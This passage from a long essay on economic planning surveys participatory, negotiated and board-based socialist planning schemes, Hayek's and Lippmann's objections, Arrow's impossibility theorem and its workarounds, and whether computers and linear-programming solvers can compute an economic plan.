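At the new prices, the original proposal's ratio of social benefits to social costs falls below 1, and the other councils reject it. The workshop then finds a way to manage with 40 cubic metres and 1,800 hours, and they approve. If the workshop thinks the figures are misleading, perhaps because it is training apprentices, it can explain this and ask for an exception. If the rounds drag on, Albert and Hahnel suggest that the board draw up several workable plans from the latest proposals and let everyone vote.

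Albert and Hahnel propose a planning board that, unlike Lange's, works from proposals made by workers and consumers. Its prices also include the harm done by pollution. They think the board needs so little discretion that a computer could replace it.

Critics often say that this kind of planning would take too much time. If a plan took seven rounds, each with a two-hour meeting at work and another at home, everyone would spend 28 hours a year in meetings, or about half an hour a week, plus time reading the papers. Computer simulations in Hahnel's *Democratic Economic Planning* (2021) settled within a modest number of rounds, but real councils would also have to deal with disagreements and absences. The philosopher David Schweickart found the consumers' part absurd, since few people know in January what they will want in October. Albert and Hahnel reply that households need only give rough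 categories, because individual changes of mind largely cancel out across millions of people.

Their scheme also gives workplaces some reason to report honestly. A workshop that overstates its need for timber makes its own proposal look wasteful and risks rejection, whereas a Soviet manager who overstated his need for steel got an easier year. But this pressure stops once a proposal is good enough to be approved. The chair-makers could claim to need 1,950 hours instead of 1,800, still score 1.01, and spend the extra 150 hours on breaks.

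Pay raises a similar problem. Albert and Hahnel want people to earn according to their effort, as judged by their colleagues, because they think nobody deserves more for being born strong or clever. Friends would be tempted to rate one another generously. A cap on each workplace's average rating prevents that, but then one colleague's higher rating lowers somebody else's.

They also worry that an active few will take over. A person who cleans floors all day arrives at a meeting tired and knows less about the accounts than the person who keeps them. They would therefore have every job combine some dull work with some that builds knowledge and confidence. This addresses the advantage that Michels saw officials held among the German Social Democrats, but surgeons would have to spend part of the week on other work.

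The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre provides some evidence for democratic planning. From 1989, it let residents' assemblies rank local projects, such as sewers and paving, for the city's investment budget. Only a small minority of residents attended in any year, but poor people were well represented. However, the city was dividing a limited sum within a market economy, which is much easier than planning production, such as deciding how many chairs to make.

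### Devine's bargaining table

In *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988), the British economist Pat Devine proposed an economy that kept buying and selling but did not leave investment and plant closures to markets. Enterprises would sell what they could make with their existing capacity, and most everyday production would need no planning meetings. For major changes in capacity, representatives of the enterprises, their workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours would bargain in a negotiated coordination body until they agreed. Above these bodies, an elected national assembly would choose among alternative overall plans.

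Take three cement works that can each make 100,000 tonnes a year, in a country that now needs only 220,000.

| | Sales in tonnes | Cost per tonne | Who would notice a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90,000 | £70 | Few people, as the city has other jobs |
| Middle | 80,000 | £75 | A railway that carries its cement |
| South | 50,000 | £90 | Most of the town |

Under ordinary competition, South would probably close. In Devine's scheme, the sales figures would be the starting point for a discussion about whether to close it. South's cement costs £1 million a year more to make than it would at North's unit cost, so everyone can see roughly what saving the town's jobs would cost. But North has room for only 10,000 more tonnes, and Middle for 20,000, so closing South would leave the country 20,000 tonnes short unless one of them expanded. South's kiln crew may know that a new lining would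 halve the plant's fuel bill, and North's neighbours may have views on a second chimney there.

This is Devine's answer to the argument from tacit knowledge. He accepted that much useful knowledge comes out only when people act on it. But he argued that in a market only people with access to capital can act on it as entrepreneurs, so the economy loses what everyone else knows. Bargaining would draw on the kiln crew's knowledge even if they could not raise the money for a new lining.

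He answered complaints about the time required by pointing out that modern societies already spend a great deal of time on administration, negotiation and litigation. That is a fair reply, and decisions about investing in cement are infrequent. Ensuring honesty is harder. Open accounts would show South's fuel costs but not how much its workers would mind moving, and each worker has a reason to exaggerate. Negotiators can also agree at the expense of people who are absent. The cement workers, the town and the builders might all support a new kiln if a national fund is paying for it. The assembly limits this by dividing the fund between regions and industries beforehand.

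### Benanav's elected boards

Aaron Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish edition of a New Left Review essay, borrows a good deal from Devine but disagrees with him about how to handle deadlock. On Benanav's reading of Devine, when the parties to a negotiation can't compromise, the activity they are negotiating over stops until they agree again. Benanav wants a system that keeps working while people disagree, which he calls conflictual coordination.

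One argument for democratic planning starts from Neurath's claim that no single unit can measure everything that matters. Anyone can discard an option that is worse than another in every respect. The remaining options might involve trade-offs between safety, pollution, quality of work and cost, so people have to choose among them politically.

To make that choice possible, he separates spending from investment by using two digital currencies. People receive credits and spend them on personal consumption. Firms use points to pay one another and to hire labour from professional associations, which pay the workers in credits. Nobody can convert one currency into the other, and firms can't save points, so they can't accumulate or invest profits. Firms still choose their suppliers and set their prices, so an engineer can compare a steel bridge with a timber one much as Mises required.

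In Benanav's model, an Investment Board in each sector decides what to build. Workers, consumers, community representatives and technical experts sit on it, though Benanav leaves open how people would elect it and whether the experts should vote. The board invites proposals, mostly from firms. A research institute or a neighbourhood group can also submit a proposal if it finds a firm able to carry it out. Staff check the cost estimates, and the board debates in public and then votes. It can fund several compatible proposals, but if only one is possible, a simple majority decides.

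Members who think a project would do lasting social or ecological harm can trigger a veto procedure. Sponsors may revise and resubmit a blocked project. In one version the board has two chambers, and a deadlock between them leads to early elections in that sector. Temporary committees with their own share of the funds handle changes that cut across sectors, such as ending the use of coal. They draw up competing plans, and the whole society chooses one by referendum.

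Benanav takes the problem of the active minority seriously. He doubts that large-scale direct participation can handle complicated questions or give everyone an equal voice, so he relies mainly on elections. Committees chosen by lot would review each firm's record. Nobody could turn a high income into political influence, and everyone would receive the same number of points to give to associations, including political ones. A universal income and free basic services would let people oppose a board without risking their ability to pay rent.

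His plan is weaker at getting accurate information to the boards. Firms that want points have a reason to promise too much. Staff checks, public accounts and a firm's reputation would only partly restrain them, as is the case with scientists who apply for grants. Each board must also aim to spend its whole allocation every cycle, so when proposals are poor it has a reason to fund some of them anyway. Hayek's objection to Lange also applies, because board members who approve a bad factory risk nothing worse than losing an election.

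In Benanav's system, firms that keep failing go into administration, where outsiders run them temporarily, and they close only if they can't be rescued. The Hungarian economist János Kornai blamed much of socialism's inefficiency on firms that expected such rescues. Benanav answers that his system eases budgets deliberately and only for chosen investments, never for running costs.

A critic in The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* accuses Benanav of avoiding the large questions. The critic imagines an Investment Board, under pressure to prevent bias and misinformation, that orders AI systems to be fair by an agreed standard. This is a problem for any board that sets standards in advance, because people may learn what they count as fair only after using such a system for a while. Benanav's essay partly answers this objection. It treats social values as emerging from the pattern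 of investment over time, and it proposes funding independent associations that can challenge the standard. But if the board funds only systems that meet the current standard, it may never see a system that would have persuaded it to change that standard.

His later report, *Beyond capitalism* (2026), proposes how a country could move to democratic planning through a sequence of reforms, each of which shifts some power and makes the next one possible.

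### How much an anarchist could accept

| | Albert and Hahnel | Devine | Benanav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Every workplace and household, through councils | Enterprises and the groups their plans affect | Mostly firms, with help from outside groups |
| Who decides? | Councils, by judging one another's proposals | Representatives of those affected, by agreement | An elected board for each sector, by vote |
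| How does a deadlock end? | Everyone votes on a few workable plans | The parties keep talking until they agree | A majority decides, or the sector holds early elections |
| What can dissenters do? | Revise, ask for an exception or change jobs | Withhold agreement | Campaign, seek a veto or resubmit; firms can go to court |

Albert and Hahnel's scheme is the closest to Abad de Santillán's federated councils, and many anarchists have found it attractive. Its board sends out prices, not orders, much like the letterbox that Bakunin's allies wanted. But a workshop whose proposal keeps failing gets no timber and has no other economy to turn to. Albert and Hahnel could reply that refusing to supply someone is not ruling them. Kropotkin would have objected on different grounds, because he thought nobody could measure one person's contribution to a shared product, and he saw payment by results or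 by hours as the wage system under a new name.

An anarchist might welcome the deadlocks that Benanav counts against Devine, because no negotiator has to obey a decision they rejected. This is close to the unanimity that Wolff allowed. But if the talks about North's chimney stall for six years, the neighbours breathe the dust all that time without having agreed to it. Devine's national assembly would also still make laws for everyone.

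Benanav's scheme is the hardest for an anarchist to accept because it has courts, a common authority over money, a sector board for security and justice, and referendums that bind the losing side. An anarchist could still borrow parts of it, such as the public accounts and the committees chosen by lot.

Leaving is difficult in all three. Workers don't own their machines, so a workshop that quits would have to leave them behind. Anarchist communists can't object to common ownership, which they want themselves, but Kropotkin would have let a peasant family keep as much land as it could work. An anarchist might therefore ask the planners to let whole towns stay out, keep their workshops, and trade with the planned economy by contract. If a few towns did so, it would do the plan little harm. If most of the timber-growing towns did, the board's price for timber would depend on what outsiders chose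 to sell, and the councils would be planning inside a market.

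## Can a society's goals be specified?

Albert and Hahnel, Devine and Benanav all assume that meetings, bargaining or votes can turn what people want into goals definite enough to plan by. Several critics of planning have denied this. They think millions of people don't share a full set of goals, so even a perfectly fair procedure couldn't find one.

### A plan for war and a plan for plenty

Governments directed whole economies during the First World War, and in the 1930s some American reformers asked why they couldn't do the same to fight poverty. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1937), in *Planning in an Economy of Abundance*, replied that planners can calculate a war plan because someone else has already set its goal. The generals want an army of a certain size and know how much food, clothing and ammunition each soldier needs, so the planners can work out how much wool and steel that requires.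 They don't have to guess what people will buy or which jobs they will choose, because the government rations goods and conscripts workers.

Lippmann argued that in peacetime nobody can give the planners such a list. He compared them to an architect, who can't start work until someone decides whether the building will be a church, a garage or a casino.

Lippmann doubted that anyone could do the arithmetic needed to plan production of several goods at once. Even if someone could, he saw no objective test of whether, for example, freedom of movement or a settled home makes for a more abundant life. Suppose the planners calculate that Americans will buy ten million cars in five years at $500 each. They can then work out how much steel, rubber and glass to order. But Lippmann thought an economy planned around cars alone would be "for monomaniacs", so the planners add houses at $3,000. Some families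 will now buy a house instead of a car, and both use steel, so the planners have to recalculate. Then a party argues that homes matter more than joy-riding, and wants cars to cost $600 and houses $2,400. If it wins, the country needs less rubber and more cement, and demand for other goods probably changes too.

Neurath, who had helped to run a war economy, thought a society could not choose its plan by calculation, but he expected a parliament to make the choice. Lippmann objected that voters who can choose a plan can also change it. A country that changed its plan every year would scrap its new car factories and leave houses half built.

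He overstates the contrast on both sides. A war plan also involves competing aims. In 1942 the American armed forces ordered more than the economy could produce, and government economists had to persuade them to spread the orders over a longer period. Planners also had to divide steel between ships and tanks. Still, admirals and generals could argue about which would win the war sooner, while a family choosing between a house and a car has no test as clear.

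In peacetime, voters often change plans without wrecking them, as when a new government finishes the motorways under construction and cancels the next ones. Lange's board would come close to planning production for people who spend their money freely, which Lippmann claimed was as meaningless as a square circle. But a board that only follows buyers has no collective goal of its own. If it decides that people should have more houses than they would buy, it needs a reason, which raises Lippmann's question again.

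Lippmann allowed one exception. When people lack necessities, they need only a short list of goods, which planners can ration, as in a siege. He thought planning becomes harder as people grow richer, because they spend more of their income on things they want but don't need. By his argument, a government can specify the goal of feeding everyone much more easily than the goal of making everyone prosperous.

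### Hayek's complete ethical code

In the chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* on planning and democracy, Hayek turned this doubt into a longer argument:

1. A single plan directs all of a society's resources, so the planners must choose between all the uses that compete for them.
2. Phrases such as "the common good" are too vague to settle these choices. The planners need a ranking that gives every need of every person its place, which Hayek calls a complete ethical code.
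3. No such code exists. Shared moral rules mostly limit what people may do to one another, and they don't settle whether a village should have a bus or a nurse.
4. No mind could hold such a code. Everyone, selfish or generous, knows only a tiny part of what other people need.
5. People can agree on some common tasks, but they agree less as the number of tasks grows. A plan for everything needs agreement on nearly everything.
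6. A parliament therefore can't write the plan. Its members may all want a plan while no particular plan has a majority, and if they vote on it clause by clause, the parts won't fit together.
7. Parliament hands the work to experts. Only the experts know which aims conflict, so they end up imposing their own ranking on everyone else.

Hayek compared people who vote for planning without agreeing on its aims to a group that commits to a journey before choosing a destination. Most of the group may end up on a trip they don't want.

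Planners often answer that parliament can control the experts. Hayek quoted the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who argued that if parliament can supervise a few controls, it can supervise many. Hayek replied that supervision works when parliament has agreed on an aim and left the details to officials. If parliament delegated the planning because its members couldn't agree on an aim, it has no standard for judging the result. It can only accept or reject the whole plan, and the officials can defend any unpopular part as essential to the rest.

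The last step is the weakest. Parliament could choose among several complete plans, as Neurath proposed, or elect boards, as Benanav proposes. Neurath's method doesn't need a complete code, because people choosing among five plans need only compare those five. But if a plan settles just twenty yes-or-no questions, there are more than a million possible plans, and the office that narrows them to five has already made most of the decisions.

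### Absent, unknown or disputed

Hayek claims that the ranking planners need doesn't exist, that nobody could know it, and that people don't agree on it. These are different problems with different remedies.

A village may have money for either a bus or a nurse. If the villagers have never thought about the choice, they have not yet ranked the two. They can form a ranking by discussing the choice, as Dewey and other democratic planners would expect. This takes time, and people can discuss only a limited number of questions.

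Even if the villagers have definite views, the ranking may be impossible to know, because a national planner would have to take in the views of thousands of villages about thousands of choices. Hayek based this claim on the limits of human imagination, so it may weaken if machines can gather and compare much more than a person can. But people also know facts without realising that they matter. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after someone deletes it. The developer sees this as a technical detail, not a question about privacy, and nothing like a price draws a manager's attention to it.

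Finally, everyone in the village may know what everyone else wants and still disagree, with half wanting the bus and half wanting the nurse. More discussion may not help, and better information won't produce a ranking that both halves accept, so they need a rule for deciding.

### When majorities go in circles

Majority voting is the obvious rule, and it works well for two options. But suppose a country has three regions with equal populations and can afford only one large programme.

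| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Hospitals | Railways | Dams |
| East | Railways | Dams | Hospitals |
| West | Dams | Hospitals | Railways |

Suppose a country has three regions of equal population and must choose between building hospitals, railways or dams. The North ranks them hospitals, railways, dams. The East ranks them railways, dams, hospitals, and the West ranks them dams, hospitals, railways. Each region's ranking is consistent, but different majorities prefer hospitals to railways, railways to dams, and dams to hospitals. Whichever programme the country chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

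Suppose majorities in parliament prefer hospitals to railways, railways to dams, and dams to hospitals. If parliament votes first on hospitals against railways, hospitals win and then lose to dams. If it votes first on railways against dams, railways win and then lose to hospitals. The programme that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

How often this happens depends on what people want. If each voter in a large electorate were equally likely to hold any possible ranking, there would be no overall winner about 9 per cent of the time with three options and about 25 per cent of the time with five. Real voters' opinions are less random, and circles in elections seem to be fairly rare.

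They are much easier to produce when people divide a fixed sum. Suppose the three regions share £90 million, and each cares only about its own part:

| | North | East | West | Who prefers it to the division above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £30m | £30m | £30m | |
| Second proposal | £50m | £40m | £0 | North and East |
| Third proposal | £0 | £50m | £40m | East and West |
| Fourth proposal | £40m | £0 | £50m | North and West |

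North and East can then restore the second proposal, and the cycle starts again. Much of an economic plan consists of dividing things up in this way.

The American economist James Buchanan saw an advantage in changing majorities. Econlib (2013) describes his argument that they protect minorities, because the people who lose one vote can win the next. This is a good argument for regular elections, but it doesn't help a planner, because projects such as dams take years to build and are useless when half finished.

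### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. As a graduate student he proved that, under certain conditions, none can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. Take any finite group of at least two people and any set of at least three options. No rule for turning the people's rankings into one social ranking meets all five of these conditions:

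- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers hospitals to dams, the social ranking puts hospitals above dams.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose preference between any two options always becomes society's preference, whatever everyone else wants.
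- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of hospitals against railways depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone places dams.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Letting one person decide everything meets every condition except nondictatorship.

Independence is the least obvious condition, and a points system is an example of what it excludes. Suppose five equal groups give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three groups rank hospitals first, railways second and dams third. The other two rank railways first, dams second and hospitals third. Railways get 7 points, hospitals 6 and dams 2. Now suppose the two groups move hospitals above dams. Hospitals win with 8 points to railways' 7, although no group has changed its preference between hospitals and railways. The two groups could prevent this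 by pretending to prefer dams to hospitals, so the points system rewards dishonesty.

Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, sets out a short proof, which uses the same three rankings as the circle. Call a group decisive for hospitals over railways if hospitals come out on top whenever all its members prefer them and everyone else prefers railways. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive for every choice, so there must be a smallest group that is decisive for some choice. Let that choice be hospitals over railways, and suppose the group has several members. Now let them have these rankings:

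- One member ranks hospitals first, railways second and dams third.
- The other members rank dams first, hospitals second and railways third.
- Everyone outside the group ranks railways first, dams second and hospitals third.

Hospitals rank above railways, because the whole group prefers them. Dams can't rank above railways, because only the other members prefer dams to railways, and if they got their way they would be a smaller decisive group. So railways rank at least level with dams, and hospitals must rank above dams. But only the one member prefers hospitals to dams, so that person is decisive alone. This contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive group has several members, so it must have just one. A further step shows that this person gets their way on every pair of options, which makes them a dictator.

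Michael Makovi concludes that the theorem makes democratic socialism impossible, in the sense that it can't achieve what its supporters want. This is too strong, because Arrow showed only that no rule gives a consistent social ranking for every possible set of opinions. A rule might still give one for the opinions people actually have. A parliament also only needs to settle on a plan that enough people will accept, not rank every plan, and it may do this by a procedure that breaks the circle arbitrarily, such as a fixed order of votes. The theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that the winning plan is simply what society wants.

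### Ways around the theorem

One way out is to stop requiring the rule to work for every set of opinions. Suppose people disagree only about how much to spend on hospitals. One group wants £10 billion, another £20 billion and the third £30 billion, and each likes a sum less the further it is from its favourite. £20 billion beats £10 billion with the votes of the second and third groups, and £30 billion with the votes of the first and second. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of voters whose opinions fit a single scale like this, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle voter's favourite comes top.

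The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's opinions closer to this pattern, which strengthens the case for planning through assemblies. But a plan involves many scales. Each of the three regions may have a favourite amount for hospitals, for railways and for dams, and majority votes can go in circles again when a package takes from one to give to the others.

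Voters could also grade options instead of ranking them. If everyone marks each programme as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the country can choose the one with the highest median grade. This meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If they don't, a theorem much like Arrow's applies.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1999) favoured using more information about how people fare. Arrow had excluded comparisons of different people's welfare because he thought they were meaningless. Sen pointed out that nobody has much trouble accepting that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) had already explored the options between comparing everyone's welfare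 exactly and not comparing it at all.

Suppose a dam raises the welfare of some farmers by 10 points and lowers that of the villagers it displaces by 3 points, with each group measured on its own scale. Nobody knows the exact exchange rate between the scales, but people agree that a villager point is worth between half a farmer point and two farmer points. The villagers' loss is then worth between 1.5 and 6 farmer points, so the dam does more good than harm. If the villagers lose 8 points, their loss is worth between 4 and 16 farmer points, and whether the dam does more good than harm depends on the exact rate.

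People can judge some plans better than others without a complete ethical code, which answers part of Hayek's argument. However, a planner who directs everything must also decide the cases that this partial ranking leaves unsettled.

Richer information also leaves several acceptable rules, and somebody has to choose between them. Suppose one plan gives the farmers a welfare of 9 and the villagers 4, while another gives both groups 6. A rule that maximises total welfare selects the first plan, 13 against 12, while a rule that puts the worse-off group first selects the second. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions once welfare is comparable.

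People's own reports of how well they are doing can mislead a planner. Sen studied a survey from Bengal in 1944, just after a famine, in which widows hardly ever described their health as indifferent, while widowers often complained about theirs. He thought that people who have long been deprived often lower their expectations, so he wanted to compare what people are able to do, using facts about nourishment, illness and schooling. Planners can collect such facts, but they still have to decide how much schooling makes up for how much illness.

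### Conflict within one person

Arrow's difficulty comes from having many people with different rankings. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that a conflict would remain even if everybody agreed. In his essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". A society may have to restrict liberty, for example, to feed the hungry or to make room for other people's liberty, and it loses something real by doing so. Berlin thought that some of these conflicts had no satisfactory solution, and that neither more thought nor better institutions would remove them. A review in The New York Review of Books explains that he still believed the values themselves were real.

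If Berlin is right, a wise and well-informed dictator would have trouble too. The mathematician Kenneth May noticed in 1954 that Arrow's framework also applies to a single person with several criteria. Suppose a minister judges programmes by lives saved, jobs created and damage to the countryside. Hospitals might beat railways on two criteria, railways beat dams on two, and dams beat hospitals on two. A minister who preferred whichever programme won on more criteria would then have the same circular preferences as the three regions.

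But people make hard choices between values every day, and most do so without cycling between the options. A nurse who gives up a better-paid job to look after her father has chosen between money and duty without converting either into the other. Neurath thought societies could choose whole plans in the same way. Berlin's point counts mainly against planners who claim their plan gives up nothing of value. It also affects how a government should treat the people a decision harms, since they may have lost something the plan can't replace.

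### Many communities instead of one

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick gave a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought it plainly could not, so in his view a planner who tries to design a single ideal society has the wrong aim.

Nozick proposed a framework in which people could found any kind of community they liked and leave any they disliked. Some communities might share all property and plan all work, while others might live by strict religious rules. Communities that nobody wanted to live in would shrink, and others would copy the ones that worked. Nozick thought this framework was the minimal state he had already defended. People may form a planned commune within it, but they may not force their neighbours to join.

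Much of this resembles Kropotkin's federations, apart from the state. It also avoids most of the difficulty Hayek raised, because each community needs agreement only among the people who chose it.

However, people often can't leave easily because they have jobs, elderly parents or houses they can't sell, and children don't choose the community they grow up in. People with little money may also have few communities to choose from, so the framework would suit some people on Nozick's list much better than others. Communities also share a climate, and, as in an anarchist federation, the right to leave doesn't help a community downstream of someone else's dam.

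### Agreed evils

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to reduce how much agreement reform requires. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted the utopian engineer, who starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst evils and tries to remove them one at a time, for example by creating health insurance or courts for labour disputes. Popper thought people could agree that unemployment is bad much more easily than they could agree on the ideal society. A mistake in one institution also does less damage, and people can correct it.

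Sen's account of famine supports part of this. He found that voters who fight over how to divide wealth may unite when a government fails to prevent a famine, and that no famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country. Governments in such countries know that voters expect them to prevent famine, and they can start relief work without a theory of the good life.

Popper's approach is less helpful when remedies compete. Neurath's farmer knew that malaria and hunger were both evils, but he couldn't decide from that alone whether to drain the swamp. Popper's approach also favours small changes, which can be misleading when an evil has large causes. For example, a country can't abolish slavery one plantation at a time if the law keeps returning people who escape.

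Popper's rule is still useful to planners because it is easier to find out which villages have no clean water than to rank everything their residents want.

### How governments pass budgets

Democracies pass a budget almost every year without agreeing on a complete ranking of spending priorities. In the 1960s the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described how officials took last year's budget as given and argued mainly about the changes. Finance ministers also limit the options by presenting a single package, and members of parliament accept parts they dislike because rejecting the budget might bring down the government.

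Hayek did not object to this. He wrote that majorities will be found for "a choice between limited alternatives" and that citizens agree almost unanimously on some functions of the state. A parliament that compares a hospital with a railway can also use market prices to estimate the cost of each. The budget does not determine most consumption, so nobody has to vote on how many shoes to make.

Budgets can also contain contradictions. For years the European Union paid farmers to grow tobacco while it also paid for campaigns against smoking. This was wasteful, but both programmes continued. A plan for the whole economy can't accommodate conflicting goals so easily. If it promises the same 1,000 tonnes of steel to a shipyard and a bridge project, one of them will have to stop work.

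Hayek claimed that the state can't keep expanding its own sector and leave the rest of the economy free. His example was Germany, where by an official estimate public authorities controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income in 1928. He thought that at such a level the state indirectly controls almost everything, so its ranking of goals has to cover nearly every private aim. This looks doubtful now. French public spending has exceeded half of national income for most of the past thirty years, and France still has competing parties and private firms. But much of that money goes to pensioners and others, who spend it as they like. A government that itself decided how to use half of all steel, land and labour would be a closer test of Hayek's claim.

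### Prices also rank wants

Market prices produce a ranking too, and planners can fairly ask why anyone should prefer it to theirs. Suppose heating oil runs short one winter. A pensioner will pay up to £1 a litre to keep her bedroom warm, and a rich neighbour will pay up to £1.50 to heat his swimming pool. If the price is £1.20, the oil goes to the pool. Nobody decided that pools matter more than bedrooms. The result depends on how much money each person has as well as what each wants.

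Market liberals can answer that the government should give the pensioner more money and leave the price alone. Voters then need to agree only on the size of the pension, which is a choice along a single scale and so suits majority voting, and the pensioner can rank her own priorities. But in giving this answer, market liberals concede that a market society must make at least one collective choice about who gets what.

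Some market liberals have claimed that Arrow's theorem counts against planning but not against markets. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, argue that a planned economy, unlike a market, needs a consistent social ranking of alternatives before it can operate. Denis objects that Arrow treated both voting and markets as ways of combining people's tastes, and that Arrow wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice".

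Denis is right that nobody can use the theorem to show that society as a whole prefers market results, but Boettke and Leeson are also right that a market can work without such a preference. The rich neighbour and the pensioner each buy what they can afford, and the oil company doesn't need to know whether society approves. Planners do need a reason to move the oil to the bedroom, and in this case they have a good one.

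### Total plans and limited plans

The strength of Hayek's three claims depends on whether they are made against a plan for the whole economy or against a government that plans a few things, such as hospitals and railways, in an economy that still uses prices.

| Hayek's claim | A plan for everything | A limited plan |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking doesn't exist | Strong, because people have never considered most of the choices | Weak, because people can discuss a few choices and form a view |
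| Nobody could know it | Strong for human planners, less certain if machines can gather far more | Weak, because officials need to know much less and can look up costs |
| People don't agree on it | Strong, and better information doesn't remove it | Partly true, because a majority can decide but the minority may still object |

Of the arguments against total planning, the one about disagreement holds up best. A planner with complete data and perfect computers could still face three regions that want different things. A voting rule or an official can always break the tie, but the losing regions can fairly say that the result was not their goal. In a planned economy they would face such results in housing, work and food as well as in dams.

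Applied to a limited plan, the same claim is mainly a reason to be careful about procedure, because who writes the shortlist and in what order people vote can each decide the outcome. It also matters whether the losers can reopen the question before the decision becomes hard to reverse. Wootton was therefore right that a government can plan for full employment without settling every other disagreement, though it still has to decide how much inflation or public spending people will accept for it.

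Some of these difficulties affect anarchists too. A federation whose members may leave doesn't need one ranking of goals for everyone, which is an advantage for bakeries and theatres. But five towns that share a river can vote in a circle, preferring a hospital to a railway, the railway to a dam, and the dam to the hospital, just as easily as a parliament can.

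## Can computers and AI gather the knowledge a planner needs?

Hayek was thinking of human minds when he argued that no single mind could take in everything a plan depends on. Computers can handle far more information, and AI systems can also read documents, listen to conversations and watch how people work, so planners may hope that his argument no longer applies.

Even with computers and AI, planners would face three separate obstacles: computing the plan, collecting the data for it, and getting honest reports from the people who supply that data. Faster computers help mainly with the first, where planners have also made the most progress.

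### A thousand years of arithmetic

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the best-known case that the arithmetic alone would defeat planners, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. He assumed that they would use Kantorovich's linear programming. For the fastest methods known in 2012, the number of steps a computer might need grew in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the error the planners will accept. If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

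The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983. A good program in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a plan has to treat a winter coat in Smolensk and one in Moscow as different goods, because a coat in one city is no use to someone in the other. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities. Computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, so one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

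Shalizi considered several ways to make the plan easier to compute. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the error enters the formula only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one part in 100,000 instead of one in a million saves about a sixth of the work. Computing only the best prices, and leaving firms to respond to them, takes as long as computing the whole plan. Planners can't split the economy into separate problems either, since every industry draws on the same supply of labour. If they waited for faster computers, speeds would have to double about 35 times, which would take about half a century.

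### Cockshott's shortcut

Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* had already described a much faster method in 1990. The program gives each industry one recipe. It finds the input that each industry will run out of first, and takes back any other supplies the industry can't use without more of that input. It then scores each industry's product by how close output comes to the target, with shortfalls counting far more than surpluses. It moves supplies from industries with high scores to those with low ones, then repeats the process.

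A typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, so most entries in a table of recipes for millions of products are zero, and the program can skip them. The work therefore grows only a little faster than the number of products. Cockshott's computer, which was slow even for its time, balanced 3,705 industries in just over five minutes. He estimated a supercomputer could balance 12 million products about as quickly.

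Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this was an easier problem. Cockshott's method adds up what a plan will use once somebody has decided what to make and how to make it. Shalizi thought it "preposterously optimistic" to treat that as the hard part. The engineers in the town that needs a bridge have two designs, one in steel and one in timber, and Cockshott's program can't choose between them because it allows only one. Shalizi slightly understates what the program does, since it also works out which targets to miss when supplies run short.

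Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later proposed comparing recipes by their total labour time. This would work very well if labour were the only scarce resource. Paul Samuelson proved in 1951 that the same set of recipes then needs the least labour whatever mix of goods people want, provided that each industry makes one product and that doubling output takes double the inputs. The planners could pick the recipe with the fewest hours.

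In Mises's example, products P and Q each take 10 hours of labour, but P uses two units of a raw material and Q uses one. Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang (2022), in *The political economy of complexity*, explain that Cockshott and Cottrell would charge industries that use up a non-renewable material for research into substitutes. If the charge is an hour of labour per unit, P counts as 12 hours and Q as 11, so the planners choose Q. This works, but somebody has to guess how much labour the research will take. Planners also need to charge for furnaces or farmland that are scarce this year, and finding the right charge brings back Kantorovich's problem.

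### What solvers can do now

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years no longer holds, because both the methods and the machines have improved. *D-PDLP* (2026) explains that the older methods depend on a kind of matrix calculation that is hard to split among many processors. Newer solvers use first-order methods, which start with a guess at the plan and at the shadow prices. The program raises the price of anything the plan overuses, lowers the price of anything left over, shifts production toward whatever pays better at the new prices, and repeats. This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do, except that the program can run thousands of rounds without causing real shortages.

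Each round mostly involves multiplying by the table's nonzero entries, which graphics processors do very quickly. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that recent versions of these methods perform well enough to compete with the established solvers. Specialists had long doubted that such methods could give accurate answers.

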